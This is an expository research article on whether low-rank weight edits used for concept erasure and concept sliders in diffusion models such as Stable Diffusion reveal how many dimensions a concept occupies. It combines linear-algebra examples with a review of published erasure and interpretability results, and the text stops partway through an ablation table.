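# What low-rank weight edits show about the dimensionality of concepts in diffusion models

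## Background: diffusion models, weight updates and rank

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. People who release these models often want to remove a particular ability, such as producing nudity or imitating the style of a living painter. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a very small change to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can do this. In some cases, the change to each edited weight matrix has rank one, the lowest possible for any nonzero change.

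That so small a change can remove a concept raises the question of whether the concept itself occupies only a small part of the model. "Concept" here means anything that a user can name or show and that changes the image: an object, a person, a style, an attribute such as age, or a broad category such as nudity. One possibility is that a concept is a single direction. "Van Gogh" would then correspond to moving a vector along one line somewhere inside the network, and an edit that blocks the line would remove the style. Another possibility is that a concept fills a subspace of several dimensions, and a rank-one edit either catches only part of it or works in some way other than removing it. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) trains low-rank controls for attributes such as age and claims that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace", which leaves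 open how many dimensions that subspace has. The concept dimension is the number of independent directions needed, at a stated place in the model, to describe how the model represents the concept there. The place matters because the same concept could take up one direction in the text vectors and many in the image features.

### From noise to image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A U-Net, which is a mostly convolutional network, does the denoising on latents instead of pixels, which takes much less computation.

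During training, the U-Net receives a latent $z_t$ that the trainers have mixed with a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, together with the step number $t$ and the text vectors $c$. It has to predict the noise, and training minimises the squared error

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2 .$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, the sampler removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into an image. Training usually covers 1000 noise levels, but a sampler can cover the same range in about 50 steps. The U-Net uses the same weights at every step, so an edited matrix acts dozens of times on each image.

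The prompt steers this process through an extra device, classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big),\qquad s>1 .$$

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution at that step. Several erasure methods train a model to move in the opposite direction.

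### Where the prompt enters

In Stable Diffusion the text encoder is that of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, and these vectors are the text embeddings. They reach the U-Net through cross-attention layers. In such a layer every position in the latent has a query vector $q$, computed from the image features at that position. Two matrices turn each text embedding $c_i$ into a key and a value:

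$$k_i=W_k c_i,\qquad v_i=W_v c_i .$$

The layer scores the query against each key as $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. With the prompt "a car on a beach", positions in the picture whose queries match the key of "car" receive mostly the value of "car". Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has influence, and the values determine what it contributes there.

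Most edits act on $W_k$ and $W_v$, mainly because these are the only weights in the U-Net that take the text as direct input. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, which adds concepts, such as a user's own dog, from as few as four photographs. They first fine-tuned all the weights and measured how much each layer changed relative to its original size. The cross-attention layers hold only 5% of the parameters but changed far more than the rest. Training only the key and value matrices, along with a new word for the concept when it needed one, worked about as well as training the whole U-Net. It also had a side effect that recurs throughout the work on erasure. After training on pictures of a "moongate", a circular garden gate, the model drew moongates when asked for a photo of a moon, and Kumari and colleagues had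 to mix in other captioned images to suppress this.

Both matrices are also attractive to edit because they are linear maps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) use this linearity to compute the new matrices in closed form, by solving a least-squares problem rather than training with gradient descent.

An edit to the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ is mainly evidence about how words call up a concept, and much weaker evidence about how the rest of the network renders it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while the self-attention layers, where image positions attend to one another, contributed to the car's features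 in both pictures. When they applied their erasure method, ESD, to only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. When they fine-tuned everything except cross-attention, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in the style of other artists. They preferred the second version for erasing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nudity never mention it.

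### Rank and low-rank updates

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}$ maps any input $(x_1,x_2)$ to the column $(1,3)$ scaled by $x_1+2x_2$. Every output therefore lies on one line, and the rank is one. The output depends on the input only through $x_1+2x_2$, so an input such as $(2,-1)$, for which this sum is zero, gives an output of zero. If the 6 were a 7, the second row would no longer be a multiple of the first, the outputs could be any point in the plane, and the rank would be two.

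The weight update $\Delta W$ is the difference between an edited matrix and the original. If it has rank one, it has the form $ba^\top$, and the edited key for a text embedding $c$ is

$$W_k c+b\,(a\cdot c).$$

An embedding at right angles to $a$ keeps its old key. The key of every other embedding shifts along $b$, in proportion to the embedding's overlap with $a$. When embeddings have 768 dimensions, a rank-one update therefore leaves the keys unchanged for a 767-dimensional space of embeddings. An update with $a$ chosen to change the key for "Van Gogh" can still change the key for "Monet", because the embedding of "Monet" may not lie in that space.

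Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to train such an update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it to make the fine-tuning of large language models cheaper. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices whose product is the update:

$$W=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA .$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, so the rank of $BA$ cannot exceed the chosen number $r$. $B$ starts at zero, which means that training begins from the unchanged model. For a matrix that turns 768 inputs into 1280 outputs, the sizes are these:

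| Update | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1280 + 768 = 2,048 | 0.2% |
| Rank 4 | 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 | 0.8% |
| Full | 1280 × 768 = 983,040 | 100% |

The scale $\alpha$ changes the strength of the update but not its rank. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues let the user adjust $\alpha$ after training. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the update by a constant divided by $r$, which reduces the need to retune other settings when $r$ changes. Without some such correction, comparisons between ranks can be misleading, because a higher rank can also mean a stronger edit. Rank is also counted per matrix. Each cross-attention layer has its own $W_k$ and $W_v$, so a "rank-one edit" of a whole U-Net is a collection of many rank-one updates.

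In language models, updates of very low rank can work nearly as well as updates of higher rank. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to two tasks. On WikiSQL, where the model translates questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. Training only the query matrices gave lower accuracy on WikiSQL, though it rose slightly with rank, from 68.8% at rank 1 to 70.5% at rank 4. They also compared the updates trained at ranks 8 and 64 and found that the two shared roughly one strong direction. They suggest that the update amplifies features the model had already learned but did not emphasise.

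A small update can be enough because the frozen network can already do nearly everything the task requires, so this result gives little reason to conclude that writing database queries is a one-dimensional skill. The same could be true when a small update removes a painter's style. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small $r$ to be enough for every task. Their example is a task in a language other than the one the model was trained on, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

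### What erasure is for, and how researchers score it

Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer produces a given concept, even when prompted for it. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list copyrighted styles, explicit content and private imagery as the usual targets. The alternatives have known weaknesses. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0 the developers filtered the training data, and training took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through both versions, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Editing the weights takes far less compute than retraining, and a user can't undo the edit by deleting a line of code.

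The target concept is the concept an edit is meant to remove. Many methods also name an anchor concept, the harmless concept the model should draw instead, such as "art" for a particular artist or the empty prompt for nudity. Some add a list of preserved concepts, whose outputs the edit must not change. An edit is evaluated on erasure quality, which is how far the target disappears from images generated with prompts for it, and on collateral damage, which is unwanted change to everything else.

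Four measures do most of this scoring:

- The CLIP score is the similarity that CLIP computes between an image and a text, and a good edit lowers it for prompts that name the target and leaves it alone for other prompts.
- Classifier accuracy on the erased class is the share of images, made with prompts for the erased object, that a pretrained image classifier such as ResNet-50 still labels as that object.
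- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of two large sets of images, often an edited model's output and real photographs, and is lower when the sets are more alike.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is, despite its name, a measure of how different two individual images look, and researchers usually apply it to the original and the edited model's pictures for the same prompt and starting noise.

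An edited model that generates a different but equally good image for every prompt will have a high LPIPS and an almost unchanged FID, so a stable FID alone is weak evidence that an edit did no collateral damage. For nudity, which isn't an object class, researchers count detections by a program such as NudeNet.

### Newer models take in text differently

Most of the evidence on edit rank comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Ziv and Sharif (2026) note in *Haste Makes Waste?* that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on the 1.x versions. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses this set-up for its baselines, running ESD on the cross-attention projections and Unified Concept Editing on the key and value matrices. *Concept Sliders* mainly tests on SDXL, a larger model with a second text encoder and a U-Net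 three times the size (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). SDXL also uses cross-attention, so its key and value matrices can be edited too.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no U-Net. They use a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), a design from *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). Text and image both become sequences of tokens, and a single attention operation runs over the joined sequence, so that text tokens attend to image tokens as well as the reverse. In the notation of *TIDE* (2026), lightly adapted, the keys are

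$$K=\mathrm{Concat}\big(X_{\text{text}}W_K^{\text{text}},\;X_{\text{img}}W_K^{\text{img}}\big),$$

and queries and values have the same form. There is still a key matrix for text here, and one could give it a rank-one update. What that matrix receives is different, however. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 every cross-attention layer gets the same text embeddings, straight from the encoder, at every denoising step. In an MM-DiT the text vectors change from block to block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out, and after the first block they already contain information from the image. A direction that an edit picks out deep in the network is therefore no longer simply a direction in the space of text embeddings.

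In FLUX, only the first 19 blocks have separate matrices for text and image, according to *ReFlex* (2025). The remaining 38 use one shared set for both, so any change to how those blocks read text also changes how they read the picture. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that in models made up entirely of shared blocks, applying ESD-style fine-tuning directly to the shared matrices can make the output collapse into noise. FLUX also receives text by a second route. Besides the token vectors, it takes in one pooled embedding of the whole prompt, which, together with the step number, sets the scale, shift and gate values inside its blocks, as *DifFRACT* (2026) describes. Editing the text keys and values does not change this second route. Closed-form methods have moved to editing the layers that first project the text into the transformer, according to Ziv and Sharif. Those layers are the nearest counterpart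 to $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the older models.

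## The argument from the rank of an edit to the dimension of a concept

The argument from a small edit to a small concept needs four premises:

1. An update of rank $r$ in each edited matrix removes or controls the concept on the test prompts.
2. The test prompts cover the concept and not only its name.
3. The edit acts on the concept's own representation. It doesn't merely detect the concept and add a signal that cancels it.
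4. The rank per matrix counts the concept's dimensions, even though the edit changes many layers and nonlinear operations lie between them.

Therefore the concept has at most $r$ dimensions.

In one idealised setting this is a proof. Take a single matrix $W$, let the columns of $C$ be all the embeddings that express the concept, and suppose that the edit sends every one of them to zero, so that $(W+\Delta W)C=0$. Then $\Delta W\,C=-WC$, and so

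$$\operatorname{rank}(WC)=\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W\,C)\le\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W)\le r .$$

The concept's keys or values span at most $r$ dimensions. Real edits differ greatly from this setting. They alter dozens of matrices at once and change pictures instead of sending vectors exactly to zero, and researchers test them on a sample of prompts.

### Success on the test prompts

The premise that the edit works depends on a measure of removal and a threshold, neither of which follows from linear algebra. A classifier can stop labelling pictures "church" while much of the original vector remains. "Removed" may then mean only that the concept has been reduced enough for this classifier not to detect it.

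Gandikota and colleagues support their claim about a "minimal concept subspace" with an ablation that compares low-rank training with training with no limit on rank. The low-rank sliders made more precise edits, which is a good reason to use them. But this comparison can't show that the low rank is the minimum, because an even lower rank might have worked as well.

### Prompts that avoid the name

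A user can ask for a church as "a stone building with a steeple and an altar". To cover the concept, the test prompts have to include descriptions, misspellings, other languages and even input vectors that correspond to no word. A rank-one edit can pass every test that uses the name and fail on the rest, and two dimensions are enough to see how. Let $W$ be the identity, let the target's name have the embedding $(1,0)$, and let the edit redirect it to an anchor at $(1,1)$. Adding each input's first entry to its second does this, with an update of rank one:

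$$W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The name now produces the anchor's vector. But the input $(1,-1)$ produces exactly the vector the name used to produce, and the rest of the network, which was not edited, can still draw the target from it.

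In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) searched for such inputs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles, then applied textual inversion, which optimises a new text embedding to make the edited model draw the target. After Unified Concept Editing, a classifier recognised the target in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts and in 71.2% of images from optimised embeddings. After ESD on the cross-attention layers, the figures were 3.6% and 65.9%.

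Searching for an embedding that makes the edited model produce the target recovered it in only 0.6% of images after gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the target less likely. If the optimised embedding alone brought the concept in from outside the model, the search should have succeeded against any edit. The comparison is confounded, however, because gradient ascent also did more damage to the rest of the model. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% after Unified Concept Editing.

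### Detecting a concept and removing its representation

A rank-one update adds the vector $b\,(a\cdot c)$ to the key or value of an embedding $c$. To remove the concept's representation, this vector must cancel the part of $Wc$ that carries the concept. Detecting the concept and redirecting the output is much easier, because $a\cdot c$ only has to be large for the target and close to zero for everything else, and $b$ can be any vector that steers the image network away from the concept.

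Detection is also easy in a space with many dimensions. Suppose ten target embeddings and 500 embeddings of other concepts are all linearly independent, which is possible in 768 dimensions. Then some vector $a$ gives 1 on all ten targets and 0 on all 500 others. A rank-one update can therefore shift all ten targets, even though they span ten dimensions. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2023) describes an eraser of the form $b\,(a\cdot c)$ as having "only one intrinsic dimension", which is true of the eraser but does not determine the concept's dimension.

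The clearest demonstration that a one-dimensional intervention can succeed for the wrong reason comes from language models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies activation patching, in which a model runs on one prompt with part of its internal state replaced by the state from another prompt. Suppose the state differs between the two prompts along one direction, but that direction has no effect on later computation. A second, dormant direction could change the output, but the state has the same value along it for both prompts. Patching along either direction alone does not change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them uses the difference along the first direction to change the state along the second, which changes the output.

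Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind for facts. Patching along one trained direction could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but replacing the layer's entire hidden state had a negligible effect. The trained direction also lost its effect when they removed the component that later computation doesn't use. They then studied ROME, which rewrites a single fact with a rank-one change to one matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to one-dimensional interventions that depend on such an unused component. This would explain an earlier finding that rank-one edits can insert a new fact even in layers that don't seem to store the old one. An edit that works through a dormant pathway may work well, but its success is poor evidence about how the model stores the fact.

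Their results are compatible with some one-dimensional claims. In a task where the model has to pick the right one of two names, they found a single direction that encodes the order of the names and passed further tests. Its effect remained after they removed the unread component. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Such tests are still needed when more dimensions are allowed, because the misleading effect also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces.

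A very strong effect also does not show that an intervention has isolated the concept. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared trained directions with replacement of the whole state, again in language models. In a small model judging film reviews, replacing the whole state just before the output changed the answer exactly as much as replacing the input did. Intervening on one trained direction within that state changed it three times as much. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding a larger effect. A concept eraser's training loss also determines how strongly it changes the output, so a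 dramatic result at rank one may be due in large part to the loss.

Lu and colleagues ran a test on diffusion models that bears on the same distinction. They had the unedited model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, then had the edited model finish the image. After Unified Concept Editing, the classifier recognised the target in 42.7% of images when the edited model took over at step 5 and 62.1% when it took over at step 10, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. The edited model could therefore often still generate the object once something other than the prompt had started it off. After gradient ascent, the shares were 1.1% and 3.2%. Lu and colleagues use "guidance-based avoidance" for edits that steer generation away from a concept the model can still generate, and "destruction-based removal" for edits that leave the model unable to generate it. They add that the division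 isn't absolute, since some methods look like removal on one test and avoidance on another.

### Four counts of directions

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so a rank-one edit of every $W_k$ and $W_v$ consists of 32 updates $b_ia_i^\top$. Four different numbers describe the size of this edit:

| Count | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Input directions read | Independent directions among all the $a_i$ | 1 to 32 |
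| Output directions written | Independent directions added to the output of each matrix | 1 in each |
| Rank per matrix | Rank of one $\Delta W$ | 1 |
| Total rank | Sum of the ranks over all edited matrices | 32 |

Within the edit to one matrix, the numbers of input and output directions both equal the rank. Across the network the two numbers can differ, because all 32 matrices receive the same text embeddings but their outputs go to different places. An edit with rank one at every matrix depends on a single direction in text space if every $a_i$ is the same vector, and on 32 directions if the $a_i$ are all independent. In the second case, a concept with 32 dimensions in text space could lose a different one at each matrix.

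The nonlinear operations cause a separate problem, because they can let an edit to one direction in the keys remove information that occupies many dimensions of the values. Cross-attention exponentiates the scores before it turns them into weights, so a rank-one change to $W_k$ that lowers the score of the target's token by 5 divides its weight by about 150, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Almost all of that token's value vector then drops out of the layer's output, even though $W_v$ hasn't changed.

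*LEACE* (2023) proves a theorem that connects a concept to a definite number of directions, though only in a narrow sense. The theorem concerns vectors $X$, such as text embeddings, and labels $Z$ that record whether or how each vector expresses a concept. For maps of the form $r(x)=Px+b$, a linear classifier can learn nothing about $Z$ from the mapped vectors if and only if $P$ sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. The number of directions to remove is therefore the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. If the label is a single number, such as 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ has one column, and removing one direction is always enough. The same would hold for "nudity" or "Baroque painting", so in this case the answer "one" comes from the format of the label.

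After such a removal, a nonlinear classifier may still find the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains projections to block nonlinear recovery as well, and the projection's rank controls a trade-off between removing the concept and preserving other information. A diffusion U-Net is itself nonlinear, so it may still be able to use what remains of a concept that a linear classifier can no longer find.

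### Rank allowed and rank used

The $r$ in LoRA is only an upper bound on the rank of the update, and an update trained with $r=16$ may have nearly all its effect along one direction. Checking this requires the singular values of the finished $\Delta W$. The singular value decomposition writes the update as a sum of rank-one pieces, $\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$, where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the output when the input is a unit vector along $v_i$. *W2T* (2026) points out that these values depend only on $\Delta W$, not on the particular factors $B$ and $A$ from training. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both factors but leaves the singular values the same.

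Training rarely makes a singular value exactly zero, so researchers summarise how evenly the values are spread. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) uses the stable rank and the entropy rank:

$$\operatorname{srank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad \operatorname{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_ip_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

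A rank-four matrix with four equal nonzero singular values has a stable rank and an entropy rank of 4. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 also has rank four, but its stable rank is 1.03 and its entropy rank is 1.18.

The gap between allowed and used rank can be large. With GPT-2 Small and $r=128$, the weight change at a single training step could have rank up to 256, and its actual rank was close to that limit. With the common optimiser AdamW, however, both effective ranks were low, while another optimiser, Muon, spread the change over more directions. Used rank therefore depends partly on the optimiser. These measurements describe single steps, and many steps that each favour one direction can add up to a finished update that uses several.

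Singular values describe the response to unit vectors, but text embeddings don't fill their space evenly, so a piece with a small $\sigma_i$ can still matter if the target's embeddings have a large component along $v_i$. A more direct check is to keep only the largest few pieces of $\Delta W$, generate the test images again and see whether the concept is still absent.

### A two-dimensional concept under a rank-one edit

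A small example shows how much a rank-one edit can do to a concept that isn't one-dimensional. Let $W$ be the $3\times3$ identity, and let a concept have two embeddings, perhaps from two ways of asking for it:

$$c_1=(1,1,0),\qquad c_2=(1,0,1).$$

They span two dimensions. Sending both to zero exactly requires an update of rank two, by the inequality at the start of this section. Now take the rank-one update

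$$\Delta W=-\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

It reads the first entry of the input and subtracts that multiple of $(1,0.5,0.5)$. Both embeddings have a first entry of 1, so the results are

$$c_1\mapsto(0,\,0.5,\,-0.5),\qquad c_2\mapsto(0,\,-0.5,\,0.5).$$

The edit reduces the squared length of each vector by 75%, from 2 to 0.5, and no rank-one update can remove more from the pair in total. It removes what the two embeddings share and leaves the difference between them. Each vector now has 50% of its original length. If the network stops drawing the object once its vector is shorter than, say, 60% of its original length, no test image will show the object, and an experimenter who saw only the images would conclude that the concept had one dimension.

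Another rank-one edit has exactly the same effect on the concept's two embeddings. It projects out the unit vector $u=(2,1,1)/\sqrt6$, subtracting $u\,(u\cdot c)$ from each input $c$. Both embeddings have $u\cdot c=3/\sqrt6$, so the edit subtracts $(1,0.5,0.5)$ from each, just as the update that reads the first entry does. The two edits differ on $(0,1,0)$, an embedding unrelated to the concept. The edit that reads the first entry leaves it unchanged because its first entry is zero, but the projection moves it to $(-1/3,\,5/6,\,-1/6)$, a shift of about 41% of its length.

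So a rank-one edit can suppress most of a two-dimensional concept, and two edits of the same rank that suppress it equally well can damage other concepts by different amounts. Neither edit does less damage in every case. A bystander concept at $(1,0,0)$ shifts by 122% of its length under the edit that uses the first entry and by 82% under the projection. The damage depends on the edit's input direction and on which other concepts have a component along it, and the rank doesn't determine either.

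*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. Both edits in the example are projections with the same kernel, the set of inputs they send to zero, but they differ in their range, the set of outputs they can produce. The paper shows that projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the projected vectors without regularisation. If the later layers stay frozen, the predictions will typically differ. An edited diffusion model is frozen apart from the edit, so its side effects depend on the range as well as on the kernel.

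Editing a second layer can remove even the residue. Suppose the object appears only if both layers receive its vector. A rank-one update to one layer can send $c_1$ to zero and leave $c_2$ unchanged, and a rank-one update to the other can do the reverse. Neither embedding then produces the object, because one of the two layers doesn't receive its vector. The edit has rank one in each matrix and total rank two, and it completely removes a two-dimensional concept.

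### High rank without a high-dimensional concept

A poor choice of anchor can raise the rank that an edit needs, so high rank doesn't prove that the concept has many dimensions. Suppose a concept always adds the same vector $u$ to the embedding of a scene, so that $m$ prompts have the embeddings $s_1+u,\dots,s_m+u$ and the concept has one dimension in this space. If the anchor for each prompt is the same scene without the concept, the edit has to subtract $u$ for every prompt, and a rank-one update can do that exactly when the embeddings are linearly independent. If all $m$ prompts instead share one fixed anchor $g$, the edit has to produce $g-s_i-u$ for each of them. These vectors can span $m$ dimensions, because the edit has to erase the scenes along with the concept.

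The layer can also be poorly chosen. A concept that lies along one direction where the text enters the model may spread over many directions after several nonlinear blocks, and removing it there would require a higher-rank edit.

Some methods don't try to keep the rank low. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces $W$ with $QW$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. The update is $\Delta W=(Q-I)W$, and this form doesn't limit the rank to a small number, even when the target is a single object. Sun and colleagues also halved the key and value matrices in a toy experiment, which had a negligible effect on pictures of a cat. Halving is the update $-0.5W$, which has the same rank as $W$, so a change of the highest available rank can leave a concept almost unchanged.

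### What a rank sweep would have to show

A rank sweep repeats one edit at several ranks with everything else fixed. If a painter's style has three dimensions, erasure quality should rise up to rank three and then level off. Ranks one and two should fall short even after the experimenter tunes the strength and training time separately for each. Without that tuning, a shortfall may only mean that the edit was too weak. A one-dimensional concept would produce a curve that is already flat at rank one, like the ones Hu and colleagues found for GPT-3, but so would a one-dimensional detector.

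The rank at which a curve levels off depends on how much loss one accepts, so a claim about dimension needs a threshold stated before the rank sweep. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) varies the rank of a component that its erasers use to protect the target's supertype, the broader category it belongs to. One direction kept 89.79% of the information in the matrix that the component approximates, three kept 98.01%, and five kept 98.53%. The CLIP score for the supertype rose from 25.43 with one direction to 26.10 with three and 26.21 with five. At least two directions are therefore needed to keep 90% of the information, and three are enough to keep 98%.

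If the curve indicates that the style has three dimensions, an update trained at rank eight should still act mainly along about three directions, and separate training runs should find the same three-dimensional subspace. The sweep must also vary the number of edited matrices. If editing half as many matrices doubles the rank needed in each, the sweep has measured the total rank needed across the network, not the dimension of the style at any one location. At every rank, the tests should include optimised embeddings and half-finished images, and should compare collateral damage only between edits that erase the style equally well.

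The experiment also needs a control target that is known to have many dimensions. One could run the same sweep on ten unrelated objects treated as a single target. If a rank-one edit removes all ten as easily as it removes one, then we can't use a flat curve for the painter's style to infer how many dimensions the style has.

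## Controlling an attribute with a low-rank slider

A concept slider lets the user of a diffusion model control one attribute, such as a person's age or how rusty a car looks. Each slider is a LoRA adapter whose strength the user sets with the scale $\alpha$. A good slider changes its attribute without changing the rest of the picture. This precision comes partly from the adapter's low rank and partly from the training target and the way the slider is switched on, so it does not by itself show that the adapter corresponds to the attribute's own direction in the model.

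### How a slider learns age

Gandikota and colleagues start from the distribution of images that the edited model should produce. For an age slider, the prompt to modify is $c_t$ = "person", the attribute to increase is $c_+$ = "old person" and the attribute to decrease is $c_-$ = "young person". The target is

$$P_{\theta^*}(X\mid c_t)\;\propto\;P_\theta(X\mid c_t)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_+\mid X)}{P_\theta(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

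An image $X$ becomes more likely if it looks old and less likely if it looks young, and the exponent $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If the ratio for an image is 3, $\eta=1$ triples its weight and $\eta=2$ multiplies it by nine.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but training only needs the gradient of their logarithm with respect to the image. Bayes' rule gives $P(c_+\mid X)=P(X\mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$. In the ratio $P(X)$ cancels, and the priors $P(c_+)$ and $P(c_-)$ don't depend on $X$, so they vanish from the gradient:

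$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(X\mid c_t)=\nabla\log P_\theta(X\mid c_t)+\eta\big(\nabla\log P_\theta(X\mid c_+)-\nabla\log P_\theta(X\mid c_-)\big).$$

For a noisy image, the model's noise prediction is proportional to this kind of gradient, which turns the target into something the frozen model can calculate. If we write only the prompt that each prediction receives, the target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(c_t)+\eta\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(c_-)\big).$$

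Training adjusts the adapter until the model's prediction for plain "person" matches the right-hand side. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance, with "young person" in place of the empty prompt. The term in brackets varies with the noisy image and the denoising step, so the adapter has to learn a different adjustment to the prediction for every picture. The low-rank restriction comes only from the LoRA, not from the target it has to fit.

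A single pair of prompts can also bring in attributes that nobody asked for. If the model tends to draw old people as men, the difference between "old person" and "young person" includes a push towards men. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a set $\mathcal P$ of attributes to preserve and attach each of them to both prompts:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(c_t)+\eta\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_+,p)-\epsilon_\theta(c_-,p)\big).$$

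With "male" and "female" in the set, the sum compares old men with young men and old women with young women. Each comparison is within one gender, so most of the push towards either gender cancels. The names of races are used in the same way.

Some attributes are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. For these, a slider can learn from pairs of images $(x^A,x^B)$ that show the attribute before and after. The same adapter runs with a negative sign on $A$ and a positive sign on $B$, and training minimises the ordinary denoising error on both. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the loss is

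$$\|\epsilon_{\theta_-}(x^A_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta_+}(x^B_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2 .$$

A slider for eye size changed the eyes almost as much as they differed within the training pairs (a relative change of 1.75 against 1.84), with an LPIPS of 0.06. Custom Diffusion (Kumari et al.) produced a relative change of 0.97 with an LPIPS of 0.23, and its outputs often took on irrelevant features of the training faces, such as blonde hair.

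During generation, a negative $\alpha$ reverses the edit. Gandikota and colleagues also keep $\alpha$ at zero for the first steps, so that the unedited model sets the layout before the adapter acts. In tests on 2,500 images, a longer delay kept the result closer to the original image (lower LPIPS) but weakened the edit (smaller CLIP change). The best compromise was to start between timesteps 850 and 750, on a scale where 1000 is pure noise. Some of a slider's precision therefore comes from the delay and doesn't depend on the adapter's rank.

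### The age ablation and the "minimal" subspace

Gandikota and colleagues tested the two main ingredients of the age slider by removing each in turn and generating 2,500 images. "CLIP change" is the rise in CLIP similarity between the image and a prompt describing the edit. "Interference" is the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed.

| Version | CLIP change | LPIPS | Interference |
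|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
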